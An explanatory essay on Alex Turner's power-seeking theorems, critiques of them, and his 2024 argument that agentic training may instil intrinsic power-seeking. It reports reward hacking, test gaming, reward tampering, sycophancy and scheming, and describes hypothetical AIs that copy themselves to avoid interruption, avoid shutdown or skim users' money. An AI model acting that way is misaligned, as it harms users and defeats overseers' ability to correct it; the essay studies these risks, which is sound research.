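# Alex Turner's Argument for Intrinsic Power-Seeking and the Retreat from the Power-Seeking Theorems

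## The power-seeking theorems, 2019 to 2022

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Turner proved the best-known theorems about when agents tend to seek power, but later came to see them as misleading about real AI training.

The theorems concern instrumental convergence, an older idea that many different final goals favour the same means. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to collect stamps will both do better with money, with computers and with nobody switching them off. Steve Omohundro applied the idea to AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual wording in 2012. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that this wording conflates two claims. The first is that power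 would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue power. Getting from the first to the second requires an argument. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, for example, but Thorstad does not plan to rob a bank.

By 2019 prominent AI researchers were publicly disputing instrumental convergence, and sceptics suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto software. Turner wanted to settle by proof whether the convergence is real. An earlier formal model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, had explicitly built in resources. Turner hoped to derive power-seeking from minimal assumptions about goals and environments.

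Turner had also been working on a way to stop agents from causing side effects, by penalising an agent whenever an action changed its ability to achieve a set of randomly generated goals. In small test worlds, the penalty kept agents from doing damage that nobody had told them to avoid, such as irreversibly pushing a box into a corner. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he did not have a formal explanation at the time for why protecting random goals would protect the things people care about, and that the work on power began as an attempt to find one.

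### A measure of power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a standard model called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations an agent can be in, and a set of actions that move the agent between states, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in that state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = ½, a reward one step away is worth half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away is worth a quarter as much. An optimal policy achieves the most discounted reward possible.

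Turner took power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals, and treated each reward function as a goal. The formal measure, written in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R is a reward function. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would collect, starting from s. E is an average over many reward functions, weighted by a chosen probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by (1 − γ)/γ to bring the sum back to 1. POWER is the average reward per future step that an optimal agent could expect before learning which goal it will have.

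For example, suppose k outcomes lie one step from s, each lasts forever, and each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the best outcome and stays. Its future reward is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest of the k numbers. The fraction cancels in the definition of POWER, so POWER equals the expected value of the largest number. On average, k random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into k + 1 equal gaps, with the largest point just below the last gap, so this expected value is k/(k + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one outcome, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Each new option increases POWER, but by less than the one before.

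POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on a goal that rewards only being switched off, the switched-off state has the highest POWER. The first version of the theory dealt with this problem by assuming that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, as in the example above, but nobody expects the rewards for a realistic task to look like that.

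### The symmetry argument

Turner and colleagues dropped that assumption in the final version, which they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Its main claim is that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. The proof works by taking any reward function and swapping which states get which rewards.

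Turner later explained the argument with a small example from the video game Pac-Man. Either a ghost catches Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man survives and ends up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings, where an ending's utility is how highly the agent's goal ranks it.

| Caught by ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
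| 10 | 5 | 0 | Caught |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Caught |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

In four of the six orders, the best ending requires survival. In the other two, death is best. Swapping the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple turns each of these two into an order in which surviving is best, and the four resulting orders are all different. Any three distinct values would give the same count as 10, 5 and 0.

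The general argument replaces "two endings against one" with a stricter comparison between a larger and a smaller set of options. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller if swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Whenever a reward function favours the smaller set, the same swap produces a reward function that favours the larger. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote that the larger set cannot lose. In the 2021 theorems, "most" means only that, among all the relabellings of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller. A tie is possible unless the larger set also has something extra worth choosing.

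A switched-off agent can do nothing more, so researchers usually model shutdown in an MDP as a terminal state, where every action leads back to the same state. Shutdown is therefore the smaller set, because it contains only one permanent outcome, while an agent that stays on can typically reach many, and thousands in Pac-Man. The relevant theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, the limiting case in which γ equals 1. For most reward functions, such agents avoid the terminal state.

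An agent with more options can always do at least as well, but an action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, so the result is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. This is possible because POWER averages how well the agent could do, while the theorems concern how often an action is optimal. The guarantee holds when two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. A choice between shutting down and continuing meets this condition, because no other outcomes can be reached after shutdown.

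### Ofer's objection

In 2021 a user named Ofer questioned the scope of the results on LessWrong, the discussion forum where Turner had explained them. Ofer thought the paper's title could suggest that it proved a core argument for existential risk from AI, and advised people not to cite it that way. Ofer argued that the main claim holds only for a particular class of MDPs, and that the paper contained about 19 non-trivial definitions but no simple description of that class.

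Ofer also gave examples, including a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the state. No policy can then guarantee any particular final screen, whereas colliding with a ghost always produces one particular final screen. The two kinds of outcome no longer match under any relabelling, so the theorem does not apply. In another example, the agent is like a car on a one-way street that ends in shutdown. Staying put keeps the most options open, but at most points along the street most goals favour driving on.

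Turner agreed that the paper should explain better when the theorems apply, and accepted that POWER and optimality do not match in the one-way street example, though under most goals the car still stops somewhere before the end. Turner conceded less on the charge of overclaiming. Turner thought the advice about citation was correct but had been more useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different, and that a paper could hedge too much. The conclusion did plainly warn that the results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Turner and colleagues also noted that irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the theorem needs, and that trained agents are rarely optimal.

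Both had a point. The paper stated its limits in the conclusion, but more people see a title than read a conclusion, and this title left out "in certain environments" and "for most reward functions".

### From optimality to retargetability

Assuming optimality was the most obvious weakness, since no one knows how to compute an optimal policy for the real world. In 2022, Turner and his doctoral adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the relabelling argument works without optimality. It requires that changing the goal can change the decision, a property they call retargetability. A decision-maker takes in some parameter, such as a utility function, and picks an outcome. It is retargetable from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, for every parameter setting that leads it to pick from the small set, some swap of labels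 makes it pick from the larger set instead.

If there are n such swaps, and they never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. This answered a question left open in 2021, when the theorems guaranteed only that at least as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, which matches the four-to-two split in the table.

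The property is common. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that are good enough. With a threshold of 3 and the utilities above, it always survives in the two orders that give death a utility of 0, and in the other four it is as likely to survive as to die. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's utility, so it usually picks the best one but sometimes errs. It favours survival in the same four orders as an optimal agent. Even an agent that seeks the *worst* outcome favours survival in four of the six orders, because there are two ways to live and one way to die. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its utility function, because changing that function doesn't redirect it.

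The reasoning about trained agents is less formal. Turner and Tadepalli consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, and ask whether changing the rewards for items such as keys and swords can produce agents that leave the first room. With DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, no choice of item rewards does so, because the algorithm explores too poorly to find the exit, so it is not retargetable away from the room. Now suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which holds a sword, and reliably learns to fetch whichever item has the higher reward. If it trains an agent to stay for the key, then swapping the rewards for the key and the sword trains an agent that leaves. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable in general, since a useful method can teach many different tasks.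 On this view, better training methods should produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power.

### What the theorems establish

The theorems compare sets of options an agent can reach. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, and some technical conditions hold, then most relabellings of any reward function lead an optimal or retargetable decision-maker to the larger set. The larger set is usually the one the agent can reach by staying switched on. The 2021 results require a finite environment that the agent can observe in full. Neither paper proves that agents will take power away from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

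The larger gap concerns the word "most". The count gives every relabelling equal weight, but developers do not choose among relabellings at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good reward functions, but replied that it may still be hard to specify one that avoids bad power-seeking. That may be right, but the theorems do not establish it. Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the correct moral values rank one of the other acts above helping, yet this gives no reason to expect a decent person to harm her.

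Thorstad's other example is harder to answer. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much alike. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will want, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

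The argument still needs a step from reward functions to the goals of a trained system. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that training a capable agent on different rewards would give it different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. They label this as speculation. In a footnote, they add that capable training algorithms do not necessarily produce agents that aim to maximise reward.

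## Turner's regrets about the theorems, 2022 to 2024

While the theorems still covered only optimal policies, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo told Turner on LessWrong that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". Ngo gave the example of humans, whose optimal policy would be the best arrangement of neurons for reproductive fitness. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but knowing this does not help predict how people behave.

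Turner replied that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to the optimal policy, and that optimal behaviour is easier to theorise about than nearly optimal behaviour. Ngo answered that the convergence proofs cover almost none of the systems people use, because they apply to algorithms that keep a separate table entry for every state, whereas modern systems use neural networks. He also argued that predicting an agent's behaviour does not require knowing the optimal policy. He knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, was not going to take over the world.

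Turner compared the theorems to the "spherical cow" in the old joke about physicists, a deliberate simplification that leaves important details for later. Ngo thought this simplification changed what was being modeled. In Ngo's version of the joke, Turner could make the cow a sphere only by giving it infinite weight. The model then seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it actually predicted that the cow would swallow the hill.

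Turner had a better reply that did not assume optimal agents. If avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve most goals, and people can already recognize this, then a more capable system can recognize it too. Similarly, Turner could predict that Garry Kasparov would not allow a checkmate in two without being able to predict his opening move.

Ngo's last comment was about the link between reward and goals. Reward is applied during training, while instrumental convergence concerns how an agent later pursues the goals it has learned, which may be quite unlike reward functions. If neural networks easily learn rules of conduct but rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, agents could do well on almost any reward function without ever seeking power. Turner agreed that this was an important consideration, but doubted that the theory made anyone reason worse.

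Turner later added a note to the exchange, saying that not listening to Ngo had been "a serious error" and had made Turner's work "way less impactful". Turner still thought the theorems showed something interesting about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, but not about optimal policies for a reward function.

### Reward as reinforcement

In July 2022 Turner made a similar argument from the mechanics of training, in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner credited many conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope. The essay disputes a common assumption about reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, namely that a sufficiently clever agent trained this way will want reward. It concentrates on policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, an algorithm that developers have used to train language models. In simplified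 form, these methods change a network by the rule:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to change the parameters to make this action more likely. A, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The training program calculates A from the rewards.

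For example, suppose an agent has two actions and a single parameter θ, and takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, it takes each action half the time. For this formula, the gradient for the first action is 1 minus the action's probability, or 0.5. If the agent takes the first action, with an advantage of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, θ rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The probability of that action then rises from 50% to about 52.5%. An advantage of 4 would double the increase in θ, and an advantage of −2 would lower θ by 0.1.

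In this calculation, the reward only sets the size and direction of an update. The agent may never observe the reward, and nothing in the rule makes the agent want it.

Turner argues that what an agent comes to want depends on which computations led to its rewarded actions. He imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is recognising rubbish and reaching for it, so the updates strengthen those computations. When the robot later learns that the button exists, it could seize it, but its decisions now come from computations about rubbish, and pressing the button puts no rubbish away.

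Turner argues that selecting for agents that get high reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but it didn't produce humans who care mainly about fitness. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for agents that seek red objects.

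The convergence proofs do not close this gap either, because they assume that the algorithm keeps exploring until it has found every source of reward, and real agents do not explore that way. Turner points out that a learner that did so could not avoid drug addiction, because it would have to try the drug.

Turner did not rule out an agent that wants reward. If an agent already acts on thoughts such as "this will be rewarding", training will strengthen those thoughts too. But he claimed that an agent's wanting reward needs a specific explanation and does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

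This means the theorems can't be applied directly to trained AI. Applying their count of reward functions to a trained network requires assuming that the network pursues the reward function it was trained on. But two reward functions that agree on everything the agent encounters in training produce exactly the same updates, and so the same agent, even if their optimal policies differ completely elsewhere. Counting reward functions is therefore not a way to count the agents that training might produce.

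Turner does not dispute instrumental convergence in the essay, and even relies on it. He argues that a reflective agent would avoid the reward button because pressing it would change the agent's goals, and that this reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have. Pope remarked that an agent might want control of the button for the same reason, to stop anyone from changing its values.

### The regrets in order

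In a 2022 retrospective on the doctorate, Turner regretted not stopping work on power-seeking "way earlier than I did". The regret was mainly about priorities. Turner had stayed in an "alignment comfort zone" of well-defined problems because "it felt good to knock out new theorems", whether or not they mattered. Turner still listed both papers among the achievements in the same retrospective. Instrumental convergence had been a mystery to Turner in 2019 but no longer was.

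By the time Turner announced the 2022 paper on retargetability, the regret was about the work's content. Turner wrote that the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the 2022 paper "less hard". Turner still defended the newer paper, saying it "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". But Turner considered the usual worries about utility maximisation subtly misguided, and so had thought "ugh sharing this result will just make it worse" whenever imagining posting it.

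On 16 May 2023 Turner put a warning at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the blog post that had introduced the theorems to LessWrong. Turner judged the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not already absorbed the July 2022 essay. Turner also credited the 2022 paper with treating reward functions more realistically.

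Turner's complaint broadened in March 2024 in the memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Turner wrote, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems," and blamed the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximisers. But the memo mainly criticised a different argument, about scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had described a counting argument for expecting this. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas other AIs need fairly specific goals to do so, so there are "more" possible schemers and training will probably find one.

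Turner quoted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who showed that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. Suppose a neural network learns four-digit addition from a set of examples. Almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to the remaining sums, so by this reasoning the network will fail on them. But real networks do generalise, because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit. In a footnote, Turner called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both power-seeking papers.

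The memo records a response from Evan Hubinger, a leading proponent of the worry about scheming. He agreed that counting functions is invalid, but maintained that the real argument had always counted settings of a network's parameters or used a formal measure of simplicity. Turner replied that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count those settings, and that the simplicity measure was even less relevant. Hubinger's defence does not easily extend to the power-seeking theorems, because they explicitly count relabellings and assume nothing about which ones training makes likely.

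Looking back again in October 2024, Turner felt "conflicted" about the papers, which had treated reward as the agent's goal. Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop "(potentially) misleading people" about the relevance of optimal policies to real training. Turner added disclaimers about reward to the paper, but there is no public record of an attempt to retract it. Turner had not found an error in the proofs and was still "happy and proud" of the thesis's 281 theorems.

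Turner's view of the 2022 paper is less clear. He described it as applicable to realistic agents when he announced it, as more realistic than its predecessor in May 2023, and as an irrelevant counting argument in March 2024. He did not explain the change, and the 2024 remark, made in a joking footnote, may not be his considered view. The mistake about reward mostly damages the 2021 paper, because the 2022 paper's concept of retargetability can also describe agents with learned goals. The objection to counting applies equally to both papers. Even if changing an agent's goal could redirect it towards power, we cannot tell which goal training will produce by counting the goals that would have this effect.

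### Defences and a separate attack

A commenter, probably Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had also worked on side effects, defended the theorems in response to Turner's retrospective on the doctorate. The commenter asked why Turner wished to have stopped sooner, since a better understanding of power-seeking seemed useful. Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but found it hard to imagine anyone writing that alignment might have gone unsolved without it. The commenter thought someone plausibly could, because researchers might use Turner's definitions to build systems without incentives to seek power, or with such incentives limited to a safe set of options. The commenter also said the theorems were good for persuading machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard. The commenter had often pointed colleagues at DeepMind to the 2021 paper, since a formal conference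 paper carried more weight with them than Omohundro's 2008 essay.

The paper's prestige helps it persuade researchers, but that is a reason for regret if it convinces them of something its theorems do not support. Turner had this worry by 2024.

A stronger defence separates instrumental convergence from reward. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximise expected utility, where utilities describe how the agent itself values final outcomes. The model has no reward signal, so Turner's objection does not apply to it. This is close to the use that Turner's note to Ngo had left open. Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.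 On several precise versions of this definition, an agent with random utilities is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and on some it is strictly more likely.

Tarsney calls this a "kernel of truth" but also proves that many pairs of options have no ranking by power that would predict a random agent's choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally will choose the first option, because the second leaves a 1/12 chance of the outcome it hates. An agent that cares about only one outcome will choose the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead of 1/9. Which option attracts more agents depends on which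 kind of agent is more common, and we can't determine that without knowing something about the agents' preferences.

The result predicts much more when an agent could gain almost complete control than in a world of many competing powers. Nearly any goal benefits from being able to bring about nearly any outcome, so Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless gaining it requires a large sacrifice or their prospects are already good. The result does not show that agents will disempower others. For example, if friends sharing a pizza will each accept any topping another suggests, each has complete power over the order without taking power from the others. Tarsney also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws.

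Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the use of the theorems in arguments about catastrophe without relying on Turner's point about reward. He makes three objections. Two develop the Dreamland and old-lady examples, and the third is that the theorems address the wrong step of the argument. They imply that agents will often avoid shutdown, which helps to answer the proposal to switch off an AI that is already trying to disempower humanity, but they do not explain why the AI would try. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, but those goals might be benign, such as saving the whales.

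An agent that wants to keep its options open may even have a reason not to take over. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree less than it may seem. Tarsney defends a claim about agents whose goals are unknown, while Thorstad denies that we can infer from such a claim what trained agents will do. Thorstad's positive case for optimism is weaker. It relies partly on a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent will act partway through a long task.

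### Models that attend to their scores

In the March 2024 memo, Turner wrote that reinforcement learning had never produced an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. The behaviour of later models has made this premise harder to defend. By 2025, coding models were sometimes writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem, and reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often hacked the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an August 2026 report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal answers.

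Turner responded to the earlier cases by distinguishing gaming a task from wanting reward. An agent that fakes a passing test may care about passing the test rather than about the reward that the training program computes. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. There is little evidence of this preference. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged its model Claude towards tampering, Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

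The distinction is real, but some readers doubted that it matters much in practice, since an agent that will do anything to pass is dangerous either way. Turner also withdrew part of the 2022 argument. It had assumed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins. After 2022, Turner came to think reward-seeking was more likely, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

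None of this vindicates the theorems, because an agent that cares about its score has a particular goal that came from its training, not one drawn at random from all possible reward functions. But an agent that breaks into a computer system to learn how it will be scored is seeking access as a means to an end, which is what instrumental convergence was supposed to be about. This weakens the reassurance that some readers might take from Turner's essay.

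Turner's optimism in the March 2024 memo applied only to models trained mainly to predict text and then given a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. One commenter doubted that even GPT-4 and Claude 3 still fit the description, since their training probably included a good deal of reinforcement learning on the results of tasks such as coding.

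Another commenter asked about an AI that reasons at length and trains for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learns to pursue goals in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea" and considered it more dangerous than training a model to predict text, because training for agency might well produce agency. But Turner did not think it was obvious that this would lead to disaster by default.

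## The argument of November 2024, premise by premise

Turner posted *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* to LessWrong on 19 November 2024, eight months after the memo. The post argues that training for agency could go wrong if it keeps rewarding an AI for actions that gain power, because the AI may come to seek power for its own sake. It assumes a deliberately simple setting with one AI and one user, in which the AI should do whatever the user wants, even steal money. A well-aligned AI in this setting will often seek power, so developers cannot solve the problem by penalising all power-seeking. They need the AI to seek power only on the user's behalf.

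### Shard theory

The argument draws on shard theory, an account of how motives form that Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022. According to shard theory, the decisions of both people and trained AI systems come from many learned influences, called shards, rather than from one fixed goal. Each shard becomes active in certain situations and is made of smaller circuits called subshards.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. Gradually, this creates an influence on the person's decisions that favours the friendship.

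According to *Shard Theory*, the Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, a strengthened shard is more likely to act again in situations that resemble earlier ones. Turner uses this to explain why people tend to care more about friends they can see, since the relevant circuits mostly formed while the friend was present. When several shards are active at once, they compete. A shard for drinking juice raises the chance of choosing a plan that ends with juice, and other shards may lower it.

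In 2023 Turner and colleagues looked for and found several situation-dependent goals inside a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. They could often send the agent to a spot they chose by changing a single number halfway through the network, and they could make it ignore the cheese by subtracting a certain pattern of activity. The experiment shows that a network can contain separate goals that researchers can manipulate, but it doesn't show that any of those goals will concern power.

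In October 2024, Turner called shard theory "broadly correct" but wished he had named it the shard "frame", since nobody had yet worked out a formal theory. He also thought it fitted agents more naturally than chatbots, because it is harder to say what the shards of a chatbot such as Gemini Pro would be. He wished he had set out the claims as a series of propositions, as the November post does, because that would have made them easier to criticise.

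The argument requires only a small part of shard theory, namely that reward strengthens the circuits behind a rewarded action and that these circuits later influence decisions in similar situations. A reader could accept these two claims and reject the rest of shard theory.

### The six premises

In paraphrase, the premises are:

1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks autonomously and reliably.
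2. This process will reinforce behaviour that reliably completes tasks, and the behaviour will generalise.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions repeatedly.
6. The strengthened circuits are likely to give priority to gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

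Turner concludes that the AI is likely to seek power for itself when it can.

Premise 1 was a forecast in 2024 and now describes ordinary commercial practice. But Turner's shorter summary on the Alignment Forum, posted as TurnTrout, is about agents "trained end-to-end", meaning that training adjusts the whole agent according to how well it does its tasks. Developers can also make a system autonomous by surrounding a finished language model with software that gives it tools and a memory, and they may never train it on the results. In that case, Premise 5 would fail because training would not reward the power-seeking actions.

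The first half of premise 2 follows from how reinforcement learning works, but whether the behaviour generalises is an empirical question. Some evidence comes from reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training a model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by copying the expected answers into its code. The researchers also trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but learning to cheat still led to wider misbehaviour. Reinforced habits can therefore spread well beyond the training tasks. However, this habit plainly violated the spirit of the task, so the result may not apply to an agent that buys computing time with permission, which is doing nothing wrong.

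The post does not define power, and premise 3 is easy to accept if power includes any useful resource. Research agents need computing time and trading agents need money. But an agent that rents a server on the user's budget does not reduce anyone's control over the agent. The argument would equivocate if "power" meant ordinary resources in premise 3 and control at people's expense in the conclusion. To avoid this, Turner needs to claim that a habit of acquiring resources would grow into seeking such control, which is a stronger claim about generalisation than premise 2.

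Developers can influence premises 4 and 5. They could give an agent everything it needs at the start, with no way to get more, or subtract the cost of computing time from its reward during training, which would give it a reason not to buy more than the task requires. But an agent that cannot obtain anything for itself is less useful, and a cost that nobody measures will not affect the reward.

### Why premise 6 carries the weight

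In premise 6, Turner denies that the AI will be harmless, gaining power when its user needs it and stopping when the job is done. The first five premises leave that possibility open. He argues that an AI can take the same power-seeking action from either of two motives, "gain power for myself" or "gain power temporarily to complete the assigned task", and that rewarding the action may strengthen either one.

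A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two circuits can each push an agent towards buying computing time, one because the task needs it and the other because it would give the agent more power. Let x₁ and x₂ measure how active the circuits are, and θ₁ and θ₂ how strongly they influence the decision. The agent buys the time with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))).

At first both strengths are 0, so the agent buys half the time. Suppose both circuits are fully active (x₁ = x₂ = 1), the agent buys, and the purchase helps. With the advantage of 2 and learning rate of 0.1 from the earlier one-parameter example, each strength rises by 0.1, and the probability of buying rises to about 55%. The user wanted only the task circuit to get stronger, but the update strengthened both equally.

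The same calculation shows that premise 6 could fail if the self-serving circuit is inactive, because x₂ is then 0 and θ₂ does not change. Reward can only strengthen a motive that is already contributing to the decision, so the argument needs to explain where the self-serving motive comes from. Language models might learn it from their training text, which contains many characters who want power. It might also begin as a circuit for acquiring resources that does not represent who the resources are for.

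These possibilities point to an ambiguity in the post, whose full title refers to power "for power's sake" while premise 6 refers to the AI's own sake. An agent that compulsively fills its user's account with unneeded servers seeks power for power's sake, but not for itself. Turner clarified part of this in a reply that a LessWrong user paraphrased. The agent as a whole wants power, and its subshards are not little agents with desires of their own. The subshards push towards power, but not because a larger plan calls for it.

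Even if reward can strengthen either motive, it does not follow that the self-serving one will probably win. A general drive for power might have an advantage over narrower drives, since a hundred different tasks might strengthen it a hundred times, while a circuit for buying computing time for one particular experiment would get stronger only once. But a general drive to do what the user asks would also be active in all hundred tasks. Which drive dominates depends on how strong and how active each is during training, and the post does not estimate these. In March 2024, Turner had objected to a similar inference, that training will probably produce a schemer because it allows many kinds of schemer.

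The Alignment Forum summary is more cautious than the stored version on Turner's site, with "a decent chance" instead of "likely" in its sixth premise and conclusion. It is unclear from the stored copies which wording came first. The weaker wording fits the argument better, because the post describes how self-serving power-seeking could develop but gives no reason to think this is more likely than not.

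### A weak case and a strong one

Turner illustrates the argument with two invented cases. In the weak case, an AI reserves more computing time for experiments than it needs, "just in case". It negotiates so aggressively that it damages relationships that would have been more valuable later. When it earns money online for its user, it puts a little into its own Bitcoin wallet. Turner describes this AI as annoying and wasteful but not dangerous. Apart from the Bitcoin, each decision could pass for an innocent mistake, and the tendency would show up only as a bias across many decisions.

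In the strong case, the AI copies itself to other computers in case something happens to the original. In its reasoning, it might write that its current setup is vulnerable to interruption, and that it can best serve the user by paying a small amount to run a reduced version of itself elsewhere. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The AI might believe it is loyal, and even care deeply about humans, while continuing to take more power for what it considers good reasons. It doesn't need a secret long-term plan to do this, though Turner thinks agents trained to be autonomous are reasonably likely to have long-term goals as well.

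This would make the problem hard for the AI to report, because it could sincerely describe its motives as good. Turner adds that a human reading the transcript might also be a poor judge if the transcript appeals to their own desire for power.

The cases are less useful for deciding whether a real AI has an intrinsic drive. Careful people also keep spare capacity and backups, and the writer gwern objected that such prudence is ordinary instrumental behaviour. An AI that kept acquiring resources when this clearly harmed the task, or after the task had ended, would be stronger evidence. The Bitcoin wallet comes closest, because the money no longer belongs to the user.

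### The parallel with sycophancy

Turner suggests that a similar process may already have produced sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users and agree with them. Training rewards chatbots for answers that people approve of. Flattering answers win more approval and are easy for a model to find by chance, so training reinforces them. The resulting circuits echo the user's beliefs as well as answer the question.

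Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 language models for social sycophancy, their term for excessive protection of the user's self-image, and found consistently high rates.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that a useful analogy should show how two situations share the relevant mechanisms. This was in the announcement of the personal website that launched with the power-seeking post, where Turner also offered $50 for any recent analogy on the site that no mechanism could justify. The parallel with sycophancy does propose a shared mechanism, in which training strengthens whatever led to a high score. But it is unclear how much of today's sycophancy this mechanism explains.

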